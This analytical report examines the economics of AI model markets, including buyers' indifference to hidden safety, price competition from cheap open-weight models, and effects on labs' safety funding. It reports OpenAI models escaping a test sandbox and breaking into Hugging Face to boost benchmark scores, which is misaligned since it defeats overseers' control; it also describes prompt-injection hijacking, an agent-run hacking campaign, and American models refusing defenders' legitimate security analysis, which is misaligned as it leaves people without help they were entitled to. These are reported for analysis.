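The market for AI models hasn't collapsed, because buyers can see much of what they are getting. They can compare prices and test whether a model writes good code, but they mostly can't see how it will behave when someone tries to hijack it, or what its developer tested before release. Akerlof's argument predicts that developers will compete on price and visible ability, and that careful developers can't charge extra for safety that buyers can't see. The used cars in Akerlof's argument already exist, while AI developers choose how much safety to build, so the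 likely result is less safety work rather than fewer good models on sale.

Companies seem to choose models by the qualities they can see. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed chief information officers for Andreessen Horowitz and found, in *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, that companies increasingly used public rankings such as LM Arena to narrow their choice of models before running their own trials. A model can rank highly in these rankings even if it is easy to hijack.

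Akerlof also described ways that markets cope with hidden quality, such as guarantees, brand names and licences. Buyers seem willing to pay for a guarantee. In an experiment reported in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), people bid for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak. The average bid was close to the theoretical optimum, and people who used the personalised AI service bid more than theory predicted. But the label removed all risk of a leak, which no real auditor can promise. Auditors certify companies' data security, and a newer standard, ISO 42001, covers how a company manages AI, but neither certificate shows how often a model will follow a hijacker's instructions.

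A reliable safety label would help buyers choose a model that protects their own data, but it wouldn't give them a reason to pay for protecting strangers.

### How large the buyer's own loss would have to be

Suppose a workload costs $3,000 a month on a closed model and $300 a month on an open-weight one. The company saves $2,700 a month by switching, or $32,400 a year. If both models do the work equally well, staying with the closed model makes financial sense only if

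$$(p_{\text{open}} - p_{\text{closed}}) \times L > \$32{,}400$$

where $p$ is the chance of a serious incident in a year with each model and $L$ is what the incident would cost the company.

| Cost of one incident to the company | Extra yearly risk that would justify the closed model |
|---|---|
| $50,000 | 65 percentage points |
| $500,000 | 6.5 percentage points |
| $5 million | 0.65 percentage points |
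| $50 million | 0.065 percentage points |

In CAISI's 2025 test, DeepSeek's agents were 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow planted instructions, which gives a rough idea of the extra risk. If the closed model has a 0.5% chance each year of a damaging hijack, an open model with 12 times the risk has a 6% chance, or 5.5 points more. The closed model is then worth its price if a hijack would cost more than about $590,000. If the open model is only twice as likely to be hijacked, which may be closer to the truth for a newer model such as GLM-5.2, the threshold rises to about $6.5 million. A company whose assistant reads thousands of people's emails might lose that much, but one that uses AI to write product descriptions almost certainly wouldn't.

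The saving from using a cheaper model grows in proportion to use, but the cost of an incident often doesn't. A company that would pay $30 a month for the closed model and $3 for the open one saves $324 a year by switching, so the closed model is worth its price if it lowers the yearly chance of a $50,000 incident by about 0.65 percentage points. A company with monthly bills of $30,000 and $3,000 saves $324,000 a year, so the closed model would have to lower the yearly chance of a $5 million incident by about 6.5 points. The heaviest users therefore have the most reason to switch, unless they also hold more data and have more to lose.

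A company can also buy the cheap model and protect itself separately. If it spends $500 a month on filters and testing, it still saves $26,400 a year and may remove most of the extra risk. It can keep its data private by running the model on its own machines. In Sataua (2026), *Businesses are experimenting with cheaper Chinese AI models*, Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, mentions $30,000 as the price of suitable hardware. That is a little less than the company in the example would save in a year before paying for filters and testing. So a company may pay for safety without buying from the developer with the best safety practices.

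The calculation so far includes only the company's own losses. Suppose that using the open model raises the company's expected losses by $20,000 a year and other people's by $100,000 a year, and that lawsuits and bad publicity cost the company 5% of what other people lose.

| | Everyone's losses | Losses the company counts |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Other people's | $100,000 | $5,000 |
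| Total extra loss | $120,000 | $25,000 |
| Saving from the open model | $32,400 | $32,400 |

The company switches because it saves $32,400 and expects to lose only $25,000. Counting everyone's losses, the switch costs $87,600 more than it saves. The company would stay with the closed model only if it had to bear more than about 12% of other people's losses.

Making companies fully liable would not solve this for the worst harms, because a company can't lose more than it has. A startup with $5 million that helps cause $1 billion of damage bears at most 0.5% of it. Insurers could normally help by charging riskier customers higher premiums. But Anthropic warned in its October 2026 filing to go public that the whole insurance industry might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If insurers can't cover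 a loss of that size, their premiums can't reflect the full risk.

### What consumers say they want and what they reward

The best recent figures on consumers are about privacy, which protects the buyer. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each person chose six times between two invented subscription plans or neither. The plans varied at random in price and three other features, so Zou could estimate how many dollars a month each feature was worth to users.

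| Feature | Average | Non-sensitive tasks | Highly sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human reviews the conversations | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 |
| No sponsored content in answers | $6.46 | about the same | about the same |
| No training on the conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 |

People spend more freely in hypothetical choices than with their own money. Only 18% of the respondents had ever paid for a plan with better privacy, although more than 80% were concerned about how companies used their conversations. About 60% didn't know whether their assistant's developer trained on what they typed. Those who did know used 0.34 more protective tools on average, such as history deletion, while each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more. People who care about privacy may be more likely to look up the policy, but the pattern fits Akerlof's argument,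 because people can't pay to fix a weakness they don't know about.

None of the invented plans included a feature that protects other people, so the experiment can't measure how refusals affect what people would pay. It does suggest that one practice that helps protect others makes a product less attractive. Developers keep conversations and may have staff read suspicious ones to catch misuse, and human review was what people would pay most to avoid. They might mind less if staff read only the few conversations that a filter had flagged.

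People may also dislike refusals. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people first rated how much various qualities of AI answers mattered to them. Safety averaged 80.5 out of 100, behind helpfulness (89.6), accuracy (88.7) and fluency (86.8). The same people then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100. Up to four models answered each prompt, so the researchers could compare answers to the same question. They measured how a one-standard-deviation difference in each feature of an answer related to its rating.

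| Feature of the answer | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Cautious wording | +0.05 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.14 |

Cautious phrases had almost nothing to do with whether people thought an answer was safe, so the small reward for caution is weak evidence that people say they want safety and then ignore it. When the researchers used other participants' opinions of each model instead of word counts, people tended to prefer models that were strong on the qualities they had called important. That result is an average over seven qualities, and safety is only one of them.

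The penalty for refusals is clearer, with a standard error of 0.20. But the estimate combines needless refusals with necessary ones, and models from 2023 may have refused more clumsily than current ones. The participants were also rating answers for a study rather than choosing a product to pay for.

### What companies look for

The most detailed surveys of companies' reasons for choosing a model come from Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in both OpenAI and OpenRouter. In the 2025 survey by Wang and colleagues, security and cost had become more important to buyers relative to accuracy and reliability. One executive said that most models were now good enough for most tasks, so price mattered much more. Companies usually chose a leading model from a well-known developer for work that customers would see or that had to go right, and often chose purely on cost for simple internal tasks.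 The break-even calculation predicts this pattern, because mistakes cost more when customers see them.

The security these buyers want is mainly protection of their own data, and that doesn't always lead them to the leading labs. In 2025, large companies used open models more than small companies did, partly because they could run the models themselves and keep their data in-house. In January 2026, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reported on 100 executives at very large companies. Over a third preferred closed models, also partly for data security. About 80% were comfortable buying directly from a lab, up from about 40% in March 2024.

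Regulation can increase a company's own losses. Most companies in the 2025 survey were moving from building their own AI applications to buying them, but companies in regulated fields such as healthcare were not, because they were more worried about privacy and compliance. This is evidence that they want control over their data, which open-weight models can also provide.

Neither survey report discusses refusals or dangerous capabilities as a reason for choosing a developer. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* cites the firm's survey of 820 decision makers in the first half of 2026, in which the leading measures of success for AI were productivity (55%) and cost reduction (51%). That survey asked how companies judge results, which differs somewhat from how they choose a supplier. The 2026 Andreessen Horowitz sample was not random and probably over-represents companies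 with advanced AI use. It also predates most of the shift to cheaper models.

Customers' behavior after bad publicity is a useful check on what they say about safety. DeepSeek did badly in the US government's 2025 tests and later failed the AI Safety Index, yet its use on OpenRouter grew enormously over the same period. It also released much better models in that time, so the reports may still have driven away some customers, but too few to stop its growth.

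### When safeguards cost sales

Anthropic lost the US government as a customer because it refused to allow its models to be used for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but in September a divided appeals panel upheld the label, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

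Nolan reports that Anthropic warned in its filing that other customers might delay or abandon purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts. This was a political dispute over what one powerful customer could do with the models, so it is a poor guide to how an ordinary business would react to a refusal. Still, a developer that did not limit how customers used its models would have avoided the dispute.

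Monitoring can reduce sales too, since some customers may not accept Fable's 30-day data retention. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% from the previous quarter, which was slow growth by its standards. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the data-retention issues among the causes, along with strong competition from OpenAI's Astra and users' dislike of several versions of Opus. Mowshowitz is a commentator interpreting the company's results, and he doesn't estimate the sales lost to each cause.

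Needless refusals waste customers' time. Suppose each one takes up two minutes of an employee's time at $60 an hour, or $2. A company that sends 10,000 requests a month and has 1% wrongly refused loses $200 a month. A security company that tests its clients' networks might have 20% wrongly refused and lose $4,000, more than the $3,000 it pays for the closed model in the earlier example. In testing, Claude refused this kind of work so much more often than GLM-5.2 that a security company might choose GLM-5.2 even if it cost as much as Opus.

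Anthropic sells approved organisations Mythos, the version of Fable with fewer safeguards. Organisations that apply are willing to be vetted to avoid those safeguards, so the safeguards make the product less valuable to them. Most other customers rarely ask about hacking or biology and probably don't notice the safeguards.

### Whether Anthropic's sales show a safety premium

Anthropic has the best safety grade and some of the highest prices, yet it received most of the spending on Vercel's gateway in July. About 80% of its business comes from companies, according to EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune that there were "synergies" between the company's safety work and building models that appeal to businesses, because "businesses value trust and reliability".

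Companies may instead buy from Anthropic because its models are better at programming. If they were paying for safety, Anthropic should sell well for many kinds of work, especially where an unsafe answer would be embarrassing. If they were paying for better code, its sales should be concentrated in programming and in its newest models.

The evidence mostly suggests that companies choose Anthropic for its programming ability rather than its safety. In the January 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues, Anthropic led in software development and data analysis, and executives attributed this to rapid gains in ability since the second half of 2024. Three-quarters of its customers were using Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, its most advanced models at the time, although a customer who mainly wanted a careful supplier could have bought an older, cheaper Claude model. OpenAI, which has a lower safety grade, led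 in customer support, where unsafe answers go straight to the public. Overall, 78% of the companies used OpenAI, compared with 44% for Anthropic, partly because OpenAI entered the market first. The survey's sponsor invests in OpenAI, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate Anthropic's strengths in programming.

Zou's consumer survey shows the same concentration. Claude was the main assistant for 33% of coding tasks but for only 7% of users overall. Distrust doesn't explain that small share, because Claude was the most trusted assistant among people who knew it. Of the 592 people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59% found Claude more trustworthy, as did 66% of those who ranked both Claude and Gemini. But 76% of Claude's users placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who knew of it and didn't use it. Using Claude may build trust, or people who already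 trust it may be more likely to use it.

The slowdown in the third quarter is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Anthropic still led in safety grades in July, but its growth slowed when, in Mowshowitz's view, its models had become less impressive compared with OpenAI's.

Amodei's argument has some merit because safety and quality overlap. A coding agent that follows its instructions and reports honestly what it did is both safer and more useful. Companies that pay for Claude's reliability may be paying for some of Anthropic's safety work without thinking of it as safety. But this applies only to safety work that benefits the customer, and a programmer gains nothing from Claude's refusal to help someone else build a weapon.

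A reputation for safety may also help sell models because a warning that a model is too dangerous to release advertises how capable it is. Customers who are impressed by the warning may be paying for the capability. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* expresses some sympathy for cynics who see Anthropic's warnings as marketing. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as too dangerous for general release, and two months later it released Fable, a version with safeguards.

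Anthropic's spending on safety does not prove that customers pay for it either. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, so it can spend money on safety even when that brings in no sales. It is less willing to slow down. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its competitors do, but will hold back developing its models only if the whole industry does the same.

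## How the shift could do harm

Lindy moved its email assistant from Claude to DeepSeek's model, which has weaker safeguards, and Anthropic lost the money Lindy used to pay. The switch could cause *usage-layer harm*, such as the assistant leaking a password because the new model obeys a planted instruction that Claude would have ignored. It could also cause *funding-layer harm* if Anthropic tests its next model less thoroughly because customers like Lindy left. The two need separate estimates because usage-layer harm depends on what the work is, while funding-layer harm depends on what it used to cost.

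### Usage times harm rate

Total usage-layer harm is a sum over developers:

$$H = \sum_i u_i h_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the amount of work done on developer *i*'s models and $h_i$ is the expected harm per unit of that work.

If a careful lab handles 100 units of work at a harm rate of 1 per unit, and 40 of those units move to a developer whose rate is 3, total harm rises from 100 to 60 + 120 = 180, an 80% increase.

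That calculation treats every unit as equally risky. If the 40 units that move are calendar invitations and product descriptions, with a tenth of the usual risk, total harm was 60 + 4 = 64 before the move and is 60 + 12 = 72 afterwards, a rise of 12.5%. In general,

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} = s\,(m - 1)$$

where $s$ is the share of the original harm that came from the work that moved, and $m$ is the new developer's harm rate as a multiple of the old one's. The share $s$ is 40% in the first case and about 6% in the second, although the same 40 units move in both.

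The table keeps the 40 units fixed and varies the other two numbers. The multiple of 12 is the gap in hijacking that CAISI measured for DeepSeek in 2025.

| Risk of the moved work, compared with the rest | Harm rate 1.5 times as high | 3 times | 12 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| three times as risky | +33% | +133% | +733% |
| equally risky | +20% | +80% | +440% |
| a tenth as risky | +3% | +12.5% | +69% |
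| a hundredth as risky | +0.3% | +1.3% | +7% |

Nobody has measured either number across the market. The riskiness of the moved work probably matters more, because an agent with access to a company's servers could do far more than 12 times the damage of a calendar invitation. A figure for token share alone is compatible with almost any cell in the table.

The work that has moved is mostly repetitive and easy to check, which suggests a low rate of accidents. But simple work can still expose a model to hijacking. An email assistant reads messages from strangers all day, so it may be at greater risk of hijacking than a model that does difficult legal analysis on a firm's own documents.

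### Displaced work and new work

Some of the work done on cheap models would never have gone to an expensive one. At the rates above, each unit of this new work adds 3 to total harm, while each unit displaced from an expensive model adds 2, because it would have caused 1 anyway.

Suppose the cheap developer handles 40 units, of which 10 came from the careful lab and 30 are new. Total harm rises from 100 to 210, with 90 from the careful lab and 120 from the cheap developer. Displaced work accounts for 20 of the increase and new work for 90. New work therefore matters a great deal for usage-layer harm, even though it takes no business from the leading labs. It also brings benefits that nobody would have had at the old price, and a fair judgement of cheap models has to count those too.

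Some companies have clearly moved existing work to other models. Besides Lindy, Detail, a startup that finds software bugs, moved 90% of its workload from Claude and Gemini to a custom model and Z.ai's GLM, according to the Korean outlet Digital Today. For the market as a whole, the split between displaced and new work is unknown. Paid tokens on OpenRouter rose 44-fold between early January and mid-November 2026, so even if every January token had moved to a cheap model, those tokens would make up only a forty-fourth of November's volume. The rest was either new work or work that customers brought from elsewhere, and OpenRouter's totals don't distinguish the two.

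### Accidents, hijacking and insecure code

These harms grow with ordinary use. Each extra email an assistant reads could contain a planted instruction that it follows, and each extra program a model writes could contain a security flaw.

Harm may spread through code from the customer who chose the model to later buyers of the software, who had no say in that choice. Just Security points out that the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have integrated Z.ai's models, and that code written for a startup today may end up with a defence contractor.

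For cheap models, the evidence on these harms comes mainly from tests, such as CAISI's simulated office and CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek's code. A real accident in July 2026 involved models from a leading lab. According to ChinaTechNews' *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026), two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the site where developers post their weights, to find information that would raise their scores on a hacking benchmark. OpenAI paused parts of its testing and said that the breach compromised no customer data.

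This accident happened during a lab's own evaluation, so the sum above, which counts only customers' work, doesn't include it. Customers moving to or from OpenAI would not have affected the accident. It also required considerable hacking ability, so the developer with the better safety grade may not always have the lower accident rate.

The response to the attack showed that strict safeguards can increase harm in some conversations, even though they would reduce it in most. Hugging Face asked leading American models to help analyse the attack, but they declined because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker, so it used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 instead. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026) reports this, citing a Reuters story. The article appeared in the state-run Global Times, which has an obvious interest in the episode, but Hugging Face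 itself gave this account.

### Deliberate misuse

Someone who wants to break into a network looks for a model that will help, regardless of which model ordinary businesses use. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published the clearest documented case in July 2026.

A hacker in Zhuhai, China, connected a DeepSeek model to Hermes Agent, an open-source program that lets a model run commands, and directed it by text message. Given an initial task, the agent worked by itself:

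1. It looked for a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and found 84 installations and one vulnerable target. The attack failed because the target's owner hadn't switched on a setting that it needed.
2. It then compared ten other kinds of software and picked n8n, a popular automation tool with a severe known flaw and more than 25,000 installations in China.
3. It sampled about 100 of these, probed roughly 40 and found three that ran vulnerable versions. Those attacks failed too, because the pages it needed required a login.

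The hacker did the confirmed damage by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 servers. Unit 42 stresses that the automated part of the campaign only narrowly failed, and that it did hundreds of hours of target analysis in minutes.

Unit 42 thinks the hacker probably chose DeepSeek because it had few safety controls. The hacker had also set up Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, but hardly used Claude. The Codex logs are missing, but OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. The hacker reached DeepSeek through the company's own paid service, where DeepSeek could have monitored the requests and closed the account, so the campaign did not depend on published weights.

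State-linked hackers also seem to choose models with weaker safeguards. Charles Li, chief analyst at the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5, told reporters that hackers prefer DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful and has "very low cyber guardrails", while Western models take much more effort to get around (NDTV). State-linked groups in China have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI, according to TeamT5, cited in Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026). The timing doesn't prove that AI caused the increase, and the researchers couldn't always identify the model.

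Strong safeguards don't stop everyone. Apostol's *The Rise of Autonomous Cyber Operations* reports that GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group, used an agent based on Claude to carry out most of an attack.

Ordinary customers add little to these risks by switching. Hackers could rent or download DeepSeek's models before Lindy adopted one, and could still do so if Lindy went back to Claude. In a July 2026 Anthropic statement on open-weight models, Dario Amodei similarly argues that stopping American businesses from using these models wouldn't reduce cyberattacks or biological attacks, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Anthropic would gain from such a ban, so he is arguing against his company's commercial interest.

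Switching could still help misusers indirectly, because customers' payments help DeepSeek and Moonshot train stronger models, although DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what people spend on its models. Low prices also help attackers directly. TeamT5 had recorded no incident with Kimi K3, which is better at hacking than DeepSeek's models, and its researchers believe K3 is too expensive for attackers to run. A price war that made K3 as cheap as V4 Flash would remove that obstacle, even if no business switched.

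Counts of known incidents can't supply the harm rates in the formula. OpenAI can find a suspicious account because it keeps records. The Zhuhai campaign came to light because the hacker's agent accidentally published the hacker's home directory online. An attacker who runs a private copy of a model and makes no such mistake leaves much less to find, so the public record probably understates misuse of open-weight models more than it understates misuse of Claude.

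### How much money the moved traffic represents

Harm at the funding layer starts with lost revenue. Anthropic's amended filing of November 2026 gives the most detailed recent figures for a leading lab. The table uses the filing's figures as reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

| Anthropic, 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
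| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Operating margin, adjusted for stock pay and donations | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic attributes its move into loss mainly to expensive computing power bought at short notice, and it also booked $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Lost customers don't explain the move. The net loss is even less informative, because $94 billion of the $104 billion that Anthropic lost in the first nine months was an accounting adjustment tied to its financing, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

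Price competition does appear in the filing. Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. That is 3.4% of what third-quarter revenue would otherwise have been, and slightly more than the operating loss. Some of the price cutting was probably a response to OpenAI rather than to DeepSeek, and lower prices may have brought in extra use that the $600 million doesn't include.

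The revenue lost from customers who left is harder to estimate. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by the token, and a smaller part from subscriptions. In principle, then, Anthropic could lose most of its revenue if customers switched.

OpenRouter's customers spend about $2.8 billion a year, judging by Sacra's estimates. As a rough calculation, if cheap open-weight models take 14% of that spending, as they did on Vercel's gateway in August, that comes to about $390 million. A further assumption is that the same tokens would have cost 7.8 times as much on closed models, again as on Vercel.

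| Share of those tokens taken from the leading labs | Revenue the labs lose in a year | Compared with Anthropic's annual rate of $68 billion |
|---|---|---|
| all | $3.1 billion | 4.5% |
| a quarter | $760 million | 1.1% |
| a tenth | $310 million | 0.5% |

The labs would share this loss, so Anthropic's part would be smaller. But the calculation covers only one router and leaves out companies such as AT&T that buy directly from a lab or cloud provider, so the true total could be several times larger. Even $10 billion a year would be less than half of the $21 billion that Anthropic added to its annualized revenue in a single quarter.

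Losing a single customer hardly affects Anthropic's revenue. Lindy's chief executive says only that the switch saved "millions". If that means $5 million a year, about 136 customers of that size would have to switch to cut Anthropic's revenue by 1%.

Through the third quarter, competition seems to have slowed Anthropic's revenue growth without reducing revenue. Cheaper developers may do more damage by lowering the prices that remaining customers pay than by drawing customers away. The $600 million reduction came in one quarter, while a loss of $760 million in the table is spread over four.

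### From revenue to safety work

A lab that loses revenue might spend less on safety research and testing, have less influence over the industry's rules and habits, or feel less able to hold back a dangerous model.

No lab publishes enough for outsiders to see how its safety budget responds to its income. The effect of a loss on safety spending depends on how managers divide the loss across the lab's budget. As an example, we use the largest loss in the table above and the price estimate's deliberately high assumption that Anthropic spends $2 billion a year on safety staff.

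| What managers do after losing $3.1 billion a year | Cut to the $2 billion |
|---|---|
| Protect the safety budget | nothing |
| Cut every budget by the same percentage | about $90 million |
| Cut safety before anything else | all of it |

Anthropic has some reasons to protect the budget. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and it is a public benefit corporation. According to its registration statement, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally elects most of the board, and the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Ordinary shareholders will therefore find it hard to force cuts.

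But the company has promised to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing, and AP reports that $70 billion of it falls due within 12 months. That $70 billion is about a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. A company with large fixed bills has to absorb a shortfall elsewhere, and safety testing is easier to cut than a signed data centre contract. Mowshowitz also thinks that the filing plays down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety, and that the trust looks more like a general governance body than a safety one.

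The effect on norms is harder to measure in dollars. A lab with many customers has more influence when governments write rules, and competitors have more reason to copy its practices. But it also has an obvious interest in what it argues for. OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and closed labs gain if governments scrutinise open ones more closely, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, say this scrutiny could become regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The funding-layer argument deserves the same suspicion, since its conclusion is that customers should keep paying the leading labs.

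Competition probably has its largest effect on whether a developer delays releasing a new model. If a new model would add 10% to Anthropic's revenue, holding it back for three months would cost about $1.7 billion, which the company can afford. Customers who leave in the meantime and don't return would cost more, and a cheap competitor close behind makes such losses more likely. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI can improve itself. A lab that believes this may spend all its discretionary money on reaching that point sooner.

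### Whether less money for the leaders could be good

Some of the risk comes from the most capable models, which are the ones customers are leaving. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were dangerous because they were good at hacking. A less capable model that ignored its instructions in the same way might never have left the test environment. An ordinary business that moves from a very capable agent to a weaker one can therefore reduce the worst damage an accident could do, even if accidents become more frequent.

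Customer revenue funds safety work, but it probably puts much more money into the computing power that trains stronger models. Axios notes that cheap models make it harder for the leading labs to justify their prices and the enormous investments behind them. If investors lost confidence, the labs might train their next models later, which would give researchers and governments more time to prepare. Someone who thinks the race to build stronger models is the main danger could welcome the shift for this reason.

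Whether lower revenue for the leading developers would slow the race depends on how their followers keep up. Amodei thinks industrial-scale distillation lets Chinese developers build much better models than their chips would otherwise allow, bringing them within months of American models. If so, slower progress at Anthropic and OpenAI would slow the followers too. If the followers can advance by themselves, the race would continue, and developers that publish less about safety would make up a larger part of it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 rivalled Fable on key benchmarks only ten weeks after Amodei had put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. But this doesn't show that Chinese developers can advance by themselves, because the US government accuses Moonshot of having distilled Fable.

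The leading developers might also respond to lower revenue by taking more risks. When sales slow, a company that is about to sell shares and has hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments has strong reasons to release its next model sooner. So far the evidence doesn't fit either outcome well, because Anthropic's revenue was still growing by 47% a quarter.

### Where the two kinds of harm part ways

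A single customer's decision can affect usage-layer and funding-layer harm quite differently.

| Decision | Usage-layer harm | Funding-layer harm |
|---|---|---|
| A company moves work from Claude Opus 5.5 to Claude Haiku 5.5 | little, if Haiku's safeguards are as good | Anthropic loses about 97% of that revenue at list prices |
| A lab cuts its prices to keep customers | none | the lab loses revenue on work it would have kept anyway |
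| An insurer moves document work to V4 Flash and adds good filters | little | the lab loses the whole bill |
| A new startup builds an agent on V4 Flash without filters | all the harm the agent causes | none, if it could never have afforded a closed model |
| A criminal moves from Claude to a private copy of GLM-5.3 | potentially large | negligible |

Lindy could end up in the first row, because its chief executive has said that it might return if Anthropic lowered its prices dramatically. Anthropic's safeguards would then apply to the emails again, but Anthropic would recover only a small part of the money.

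Filters, limits on what an agent may do without approval, and scans of generated code all reduce accidents and hijacking, whoever trained the model. Published test results would help buyers decide where they need these protections. Just Security proposes government standards for measuring how easily a model can be hijacked or talked out of its refusals. Cloud companies could adopt these standards before any law required it. Just Security estimates that $60 million a year, about eight hours of Anthropic's revenue, would pay for a robust government testing operation, including regular evaluations of Chinese models.

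None of this stops a deliberate attacker, who can leave the filters off. To protect against misuse, developers have to test for dangerous abilities and leave dangerous material out of the training data before they release the weights, or else defenders have to repair flaws faster. Amodei wants mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and accepts that it would work only if China took part. He doubts that wide access to strong models favours defenders, and cites biology, where an attacker might need only widely available materials while a defender might need years to produce a vaccine. Hugging Face's experience with GLM-5.2 supports the opposite view in computer security, and is also a reason for the leading labs to give verified defenders quick access to models that won't refuse their requests.

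Better filters on DeepSeek's models would not increase Anthropic's safety budget, and might even shrink it by removing a reason to stay with Claude. Harm to safety funding calls for measures that keep safety work from depending on sales. Governments and foundations can pay for safety research directly, and a testing requirement that covers every developer would stop a careless one from saving money by skipping the tests. Restrictions on chips and distillation, which Amodei also supports, would instead raise competitors' costs. They would protect the leading labs' revenue but would not oblige the labs to spend the extra money on safety.

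## Cheap models and open-weight releases from the leading labs

A company that leaves Claude for DeepSeek to save money could often save as much by switching to a cheaper Claude model, if Anthropic sells one that can do the work. OpenAI and Anthropic now sell small models at about DeepSeek's prices. Some American companies also publish weights, so a customer that wants its own copy of a model doesn't have to use a Chinese one. These offers can keep work with developers that test their models more, but if a lab charges a twentieth as much for the same work, its revenue from that work falls by 95%.

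### Price cuts since July 2026

The price of Luna, OpenAI's smallest model, fell by about 90% in less than two months.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 | $6.00 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $1.20 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 |

*Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reports the July cut, and Franzen (2026), *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, reports the September one. OpenAI told Franzen that the September prices were permanent and that running the models more efficiently had made them possible.

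Two weeks later Anthropic released Haiku 5.5 at the same price as Luna, down from $1 and $5 for Haiku 4.5. The two labs now charge the same prices at three levels. Luna and Haiku 5.5 cost 10 and 50 cents, GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost $2 and $10, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 cost $8 and $40. OpenAI brought Astra to its current price with a 20% cut in November, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

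Claude Haiku 5.5 saves users less than the 90% cut in its price per token suggests. Its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, produces about 30% more tokens from the same text than Haiku 4.5's did, according to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* page. That alone reduces the saving to 87%, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) puts the average saving at around 75%. Prompts of more than 100,000 tokens also cost five times as much per token. Luna's price doesn't rise until 272,000 tokens, and then by less, as Willison (2026) points out in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*.

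Google's small models have become more expensive. Gemini 2.0 Flash cost 10 cents per million input tokens in February 2025, according to Du. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* lists Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash at 75 cents, rising to $1.50 on 1 January 2027. The newer models can do much more, so these prices are not directly comparable with the 2025 price. Digital Matters' *Gemini 3.8 Flash Costs 57% More to Run Than 3.7 Flash* (2026) compares the two newer models on the same benchmark at the same list price. With both increases, a customer who upgrades from 3.7 to 3.8 and stays into January could pay about three times as much for the same job.

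### How the prices compare with Chinese models

The table shows what the coding session from earlier sections (50,000 tokens in, 15,000 out) costs without discounts. Franzen collected the Chinese prices in September from the developers' own services.

| Model | Developer | Input | Output | Coding session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | Xiaomi | $0.14 | $0.28 | 1.1¢ |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | $0.10 | $0.50 | 1.3¢ |
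| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | $0.10 | $0.50 | 1.3¢ |
| V4.1 Flash, off-peak | DeepSeek | $0.15 | $0.60 | 1.7¢ |
| V4.1 Flash, peak hours | DeepSeek | $0.30 | $1.20 | 3.3¢ |
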